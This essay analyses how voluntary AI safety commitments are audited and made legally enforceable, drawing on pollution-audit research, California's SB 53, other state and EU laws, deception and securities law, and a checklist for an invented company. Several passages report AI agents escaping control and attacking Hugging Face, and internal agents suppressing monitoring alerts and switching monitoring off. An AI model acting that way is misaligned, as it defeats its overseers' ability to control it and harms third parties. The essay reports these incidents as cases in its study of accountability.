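The White House Accord resembles an earlier attempt by the chemical industry to regulate itself. A leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and public trust in chemical companies collapsed. In 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to join. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and protecting workers. In its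 early years the programme had no outside audits and no explicit penalties for members who didn't follow the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used US government data from 1987 to 1996 on toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted from its size and industry. Members polluted more than similar companies outside the programme and, after it began, improved more slowly.

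Companies chose whether to join the association, so this was not an experiment. Those that joined may have had harder problems to fix, and the programme could also have raised standards among non-members, which would hide some of its benefit. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a public pledge and peer pressure are enough. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join to improve their reputation and change little. Signing the accord is not evidence that a company is safer than one that didn't sign.

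### What happened when auditors stopped working for the audited

An outside auditor's checks are unreliable if the auditor wants to please the company. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan showed this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

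The researchers left about half of the plants under this system. For the other half, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit on particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

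As with false claims under an escape clause, an auditor's expected penalty for lying has to exceed the gain. The gain here is the future business, worth *R*, that the auditor would lose by reporting a failure. If *R* is 30 and someone rechecks one report in five, the penalty has to exceed 150. If the company has no say in who audits it next, *R* falls to almost nothing and even a small penalty is enough to deter lying.

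The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecking together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. The regulator could also close the plants, which gave their operators a reason to care what the auditors wrote.

AI arrangements have few of these features. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The arrangements do better on payment, because Transluce accepts none from OpenAI, and Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But an evaluator that takes no money can still want to be invited back. The invitation brings it data, influence and standing that no other employer can offer, so *R* is not zero. Neither company has announced that a second team will repeat a random sample of its evaluators' checks.

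The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to set up a system of checks like Gujarat's. Each company would pay into a common fund in proportion to its spending on computing. An administrator whom no company could dismiss would take a list of qualified evaluators, exclude those with conflicts of interest, and choose at random from the rest. A second team would repeat one check in five. The list would be short at first, but rival companies can use the same evaluator instead of each choosing its own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes one exercise in which METR assessed four companies.

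Rechecking would work best for promises about definite facts, such as who can read the model weights or when a test finished. Unlike a pollution reading, whether a model is misaligned is a judgement on which two honest experts may disagree. For such judgements, the second team should check whether the evaluator saw enough evidence and followed its stated method, but should not revisit the conclusion.

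### Whether outsiders know enough

A developer's own staff know its systems far better than visiting investigators can, and much of the work is too large for a small team. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI and had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have teams of resident examiners.

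Krell is right about scale, but a small team can still find serious faults, as METR did with Anthropic's survey. Checking whether a company kept a promise also often takes less expertise than judging whether its model is dangerous. For example, an ordinary auditor can check who has access to the model weights.

The people who understand frontier models best may also lack independence, because they tend to have worked, studied or lived with the people who build them. Gyges argues that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's to meet the standards that apply to financial auditors, and METR has disclosed that it has strong social ties with employees of AI companies and shares an office building with some of them. A company could reduce this problem by having auditors with no ties to the industry check records, access and deadlines, while specialists examine the models and publish any personal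 connections.

### Whether secrets would leak

AI companies have a better reason for secrecy than most companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the heavy redactions in METR's November study by arguing that the details would help rivals and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

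This is a good argument for limiting what evaluators publish, but a weak one for limiting what they see. METR's embedded team has signed binding confidentiality agreements and doesn't share its work with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic could protect its most sensitive material further by letting evaluators read it on site without taking copies.

A company that does its own redacting can remove embarrassing facts along with secret ones. Under OpenAI's terms with Apollo, an unfavourable finding is not by itself a reason for redaction, but readers cannot check whether OpenAI follows this rule. A neutral person who can read the full text should settle disputes over redactions. At OpenAI that could be a member of the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic a trustee.

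### Whether boards will stop a release

Directors have financial reasons not to halt a profitable product. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its board can expect complaints from investors within hours of delaying a model. The Trust and the Foundation reduce this pressure but don't remove it. Outside evaluators are under less financial pressure, but none of those at Anthropic or OpenAI can stop anything.

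A company could let the evaluator pause a release for up to 14 days if it finds that the company has broken a named commitment. A permanent veto would let a mistaken or overcautious evaluator block a safe model indefinitely and answer to nobody. The independent directors would have to vote within the 14 days, after hearing from the evaluator without management in the room. They could still put the investors first and vote to go ahead, but the company would then publish the finding, their reasons and how each of them voted.

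## When a voluntary commitment becomes legally enforceable

Outside evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation, but courts and regulators can demand documents and impose penalties without being invited. A voluntary promise can come under their authority in several ways. A legislature can order companies to follow their own published policies, as California has done. A company that falsely claims to be keeping a promise may be deceiving its customers or investors. A company can also put a promise in a contract, or in an agreement with public officials, as OpenAI did with two attorneys general when it restructured in 2025.

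Most of the law that can make a voluntary commitment enforceable concerns false statements, so a company that openly drops a promise may not be liable. California's SB 53 goes further, because a large developer violates it simply by not following its own policy.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying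 out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from models the company uses internally. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company must do what its framework promises, so one that promises only to consider pausing at a threshold must consider it but doesn't have to pause.

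A large developer must also publish a report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. Under such a rule, Google probably could not have waited 22 days to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it might have argued that its "experimental" release was exempt because it was mainly for evaluation.

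No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. So an honest mistake about a safeguard is lawful, but a company that repeats the claim after its own auditors have disproved it probably loses the exemption.

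If a company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't require advance notice, or that the justification be good. A company could therefore weaken a rule shortly before releasing a model that would have broken it, as long as it published both documents within 30 days.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The law doesn't specify how to count violations when one omission affects several models.

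The attorney general also needs some way to learn whether developers are keeping promises that outsiders can't check. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection does not cover reports to an outside evaluator or a journalist.

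### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and signed the agreed amendment in March 2026. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law does not require third-party audits or include whistleblower protections. The law bans the same kinds of false statement as SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days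 in California.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls this requirement a first. The bill also has rules on what auditors may see and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. But each company will apparently choose its own auditor, so auditors could face the same pressure to please clients that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat.

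The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A company can sign the voluntary code of practice for such models and then use its compliance with the code as evidence that it is obeying the Act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but the Act still applies to its models.

The code also sets stricter requirements for what a framework contains. Signatories must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice (quoted in METR, 2025). That definition leaves room for argument, but a signatory can't meet the requirement just by writing down what it already does.

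| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| What the framework must contain | Ten subjects, with no minimum standard | Similar to California | Similar to California | State of the art, for companies that sign the code |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
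| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that critics say would override significant parts of the state laws.

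### Deception law and the White House Accord

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has used the Act to enforce promises that no law required companies to make. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company accepted a binding order in 2012. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order. The FTC also pursued companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary programme for transferring personal data from Europe.

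The Privacy Shield cases are a fairly close parallel to the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to layers of internal and outside checks on their models. The accord is nonbinding, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes, so a company doesn't break the law merely by signing it and never hiring an auditor. But if the company tells customers that an independent auditor has found its controls effective when no auditor has examined them, the FTC could call that deceptive.

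A case based only on the signature would be much harder. The accord's terms are loose enough that a company could usually claim to be following them, and the FTC would have to show that consumers cared about the signature. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for violating a later order or a specific rule. Private citizens can't sue under the Act. The current administration also presented the accord as an alternative to regulation, so its officials may be reluctant to make it a source of liability.

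States have their own deception laws, and California has used one against an AI developer. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If the state proves this, OpenAI will be liable partly because of assurances it gave voluntarily.

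The state's two claims rest on the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million penalty, and courts can find many violations in a single case. In a case about pelvic implants, California courts counted each misleading communication separately and approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson.

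OpenAI told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about who the state chose to sue, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they have lost money or property. Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business four days before the state sued OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites escaped agents at several companies and seeks court orders, not damages. The plaintiffs may struggle to show a loss, but unlike a penalty under SB 53, their suit doesn't require the attorney general to act.

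### What a company tells investors

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors gained a way to sue over its statements about safety. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a materially false or misleading statement in the document that registers its shares, even if the mistake was honest. The legal protection that listed companies usually have for forecasts doesn't cover an initial public offering.

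In its October filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had already decided to delay pretraining, so a court could establish whether that statement was false. The filing's warning about the consequences of inadequate safety measures is much harder to challenge because it contains no promise.

Two rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California suggest which statements can make a company liable to its investors. In 2017 the court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard investors after the chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, largely because the code expressed aspirations. In 2021 it allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, which had warned that security problems could happen when it allegedly already knew of one. An AI company can therefore probably tell investors that it aims to be careful without becoming liable, but it risks liability if it describes a safeguard's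 failure as only a possibility after the safeguard has failed. Anthropic had at least published the eleven-month gap in its misuse filter before it filed.

Securities law protects people who lose money on shares. If a company breaks a safety promise and its share price doesn't fall, investors have little to claim, however much danger the company created. SB 53, by contrast, excludes a fall in the value of shares from the damage that counts towards a catastrophe.

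### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 more than once. Its first allegation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the framework required extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy" (the ability to work independently for long periods). It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy (Fortune, 2026).

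In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. The framework states that it is the one SB 53 requires, and it also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the EU code. It covers four kinds of risk and defines tiers from one to three for most of them. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since released GPT-5.6, a preview of it, and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers, and had broken the law at least three times that year.

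Forlini describes the tiers as a firm commitment for every new model, but OpenAI says only that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it never expressly promises to publish a tier. The strength of the allegation depends on the kind of risk.

| Risk | Tiers in the legal framework | What OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | A "Critical" rating under the Preparedness Framework, defined in almost the same words as Tier 3 |
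| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | No tier, but an assessment under the Preparedness Framework |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly described as "exploratory" | No tier, and no equivalent assessment according to the Midas Project |

The complaint is weakest on manipulation, because OpenAI had no tiers to assign there. On cyberattacks, a reader could work out the tier from the "Critical" rating, so omitting it did little harm.

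The case is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI's framework lists this among the risks whose severity and probability the company "currently" estimates, so OpenAI can't easily argue that an estimate was impracticable. If OpenAI assigned a tier, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the result when it deployed the model. If it didn't, it needs to explain why it could estimate the risk in May but not in September. The word "exploratory" gives OpenAI some room, but it suggests that the tiers may change, not that OpenAI may omit them.

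People could also have learned something useful from the missing tier. One of the framework's examples for Tier 2 is a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring systems. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

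OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied, and that the newer document, its legal framework, explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, so a company can't treat the framework as only a description of existing practice, as OpenAI's wording suggests. The rule on misleading claims about compliance also covers OpenAI's statement of confidence, unless that statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

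The attorney general has announced no action over the missing tiers. Around the start of October, his office subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The November suit also centres on agents that escaped control. If the state did pursue the tiers and won, a court could count one violation for each release, for a maximum penalty of $3 million. If it counted each missing tier separately and left out manipulation, the maximum would be $9 million.

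### Why companies keep two frameworks

OpenAI now has one framework for regulators and another for practices that it says "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz reproduces a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic was the first company to create such a document. Calvin also objects that it is weaker than the main policy and has no binding rules on models the company uses internally. Amodei defended both this arrangement and the February rewrite of the main policy as necessary for flexibility.

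A company may have ordinary reasons to keep its voluntary policy separate from the documents the law requires. California and the EU each define severe risk in their own way, and the company may want its policy to cover models too small for the legal definitions. It may also want to try a new kind of threshold without risking a penalty if the threshold is badly designed. And if every ambitious commitment created a legal duty, company lawyers would have good reason to delete them.

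But separating the documents lets a company earn its reputation from the more demanding one while being legally bound only by the less demanding one. If OpenAI broke the Preparedness Framework today, it could argue that SB 53 requires it to follow only the Frontier Governance Framework, which did not exist when the Midas Project made its allegation in February. OpenAI may have created the second framework for another reason, since the Commission's power to impose fines was due to begin that August.

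The legal document can also leave out important work. OpenAI's framework applies to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around oversight. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and in a research environment, so it is unclear how much of the framework would have applied to them. This may be one reason that older laws on deception and nuisance were more useful to California.

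A company that keeps its voluntary commitments separate from its legal framework can still be liable for what it says about them. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk covers a claim wherever the company makes it, including in a voluntary policy, a blog post or an interview. A company that still advertises a voluntary safeguard after secretly abandoning it could therefore break the law even if its legal framework never mentions the safeguard.

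A company could reduce the confusion by publishing a table that lists each safety promise, the document that contains it, and whether the company accepts a legal duty to keep it. It should also move a voluntary rule into the legal framework after following it for about a year. If it doesn't, regulators could ask why.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one, which in theory should lead companies to promise less. OpenAI's legal framework is consistent with that theory. Under it, OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts and must not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, requires safeguards at named thresholds.

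However, the legal framework adds manipulation and loss of control, which the older document does not treat as separate categories. Legal duties seem to have led OpenAI to address more risks but commit less firmly on each. Other developers' frameworks also became fuller as legal deadlines approached, while their promises to pause weakened.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the law may not have caused the withdrawal. Anthropic gave other reasons, and a company with a separate compliance framework had less to fear from keeping a strong voluntary one. Frameworks were also vague before any of these laws was in force, as Stelling and colleagues found in 2025, though some companies may already have been writing with future laws in mind.

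The penalties are probably too small to explain much of companies' behaviour by themselves. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, so a company that thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking a promise once faces an expected penalty of at most $100,000, even if it is certain that the state would find out and win. A large developer might spend more than that on one safety test. Companies probably worry more about lawsuits that expose internal documents, or about a court order to stop a project.

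Minimum standards would address the problem more directly than larger fines. If every framework had to include outside testing before release, a company couldn't avoid the duty by leaving it out. The EU code comes closest to this. Illinois's audits won't require companies to promise more. Because they will make broken promises easier to detect, on their own they could give companies another reason to promise less.

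Research on pollution offers some evidence about when companies follow through on their commitments. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a government programme that reduced penalties for plants that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

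Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because they saw the commitment as a way to placate the regulator. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's own wish to do right but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

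Plants chose whether to make the commitment, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. Regulators can also measure chimney smoke more easily than they can judge a model's alignment. Still, the findings suggest that regular inspection matters more than the threat that prompted the commitment. California's SB 53 provides for a penalty but not for routine inspections. The finding on poor records is also a reason to inspect a company more often after a breach, rather than simply accept a new commitment from it.

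### What to do when a shortfall may break the law

Larkfield, the invented company that released a model called Tern 4 before outside testing was complete, would have violated SB 53 if its promise had been part of its framework under that law. The penalty would have been up to $1 million. If four weeks of sales were worth more than that, Larkfield's chief executive might have chosen to launch early and pay the penalty.

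Larkfield's lawyers would probably have advised against the candid notice, because in it the company admits that it could have complied and chose not to. But the vague notice might have been a second violation, because it implied that Larkfield had kept its promise.

1. Deal with the danger before settling the legal question. Larkfield could restrict Tern 4 or take it off sale the same day, without deciding whether it had broken any law.
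2. Save the evidence. Staff should stop any automatic deletion and keep the test records, the messages about the decision, and the version of the framework that applied at the time.
3. Make a list of which laws apply and when each requires a report. A missed promise isn't necessarily a reportable incident, but if it led to one, California allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027 New York allows 72 hours.
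4. Correct every statement that is no longer true, including those on the website, in sales contracts and in documents for investors. Once managers know that a claim is false, they can't rely on the good-faith exception if they repeat it.
5. Give regulators, investors and the public the same account of what happened. SB 53 doesn't promise leniency to companies that come forward, but a regulator who finds two versions will have reason to doubt both.
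6. Publish the facts without arguing the law. Larkfield can state that testing was incomplete without conceding that this was a violation. Lawyers should check the notice for accuracy, but the head of safety should have to approve anything they remove.
7. Leave the framework alone until the company has explained the shortfall. Rewriting it can't undo an earlier violation and will look like an attempt to hide one. If the rule really does need to change, the published justification should mention the shortfall.
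8. Protect the employees who raised the problem. Managers should not discipline any of them over the disclosure without approval from an independent director who has read the original report.
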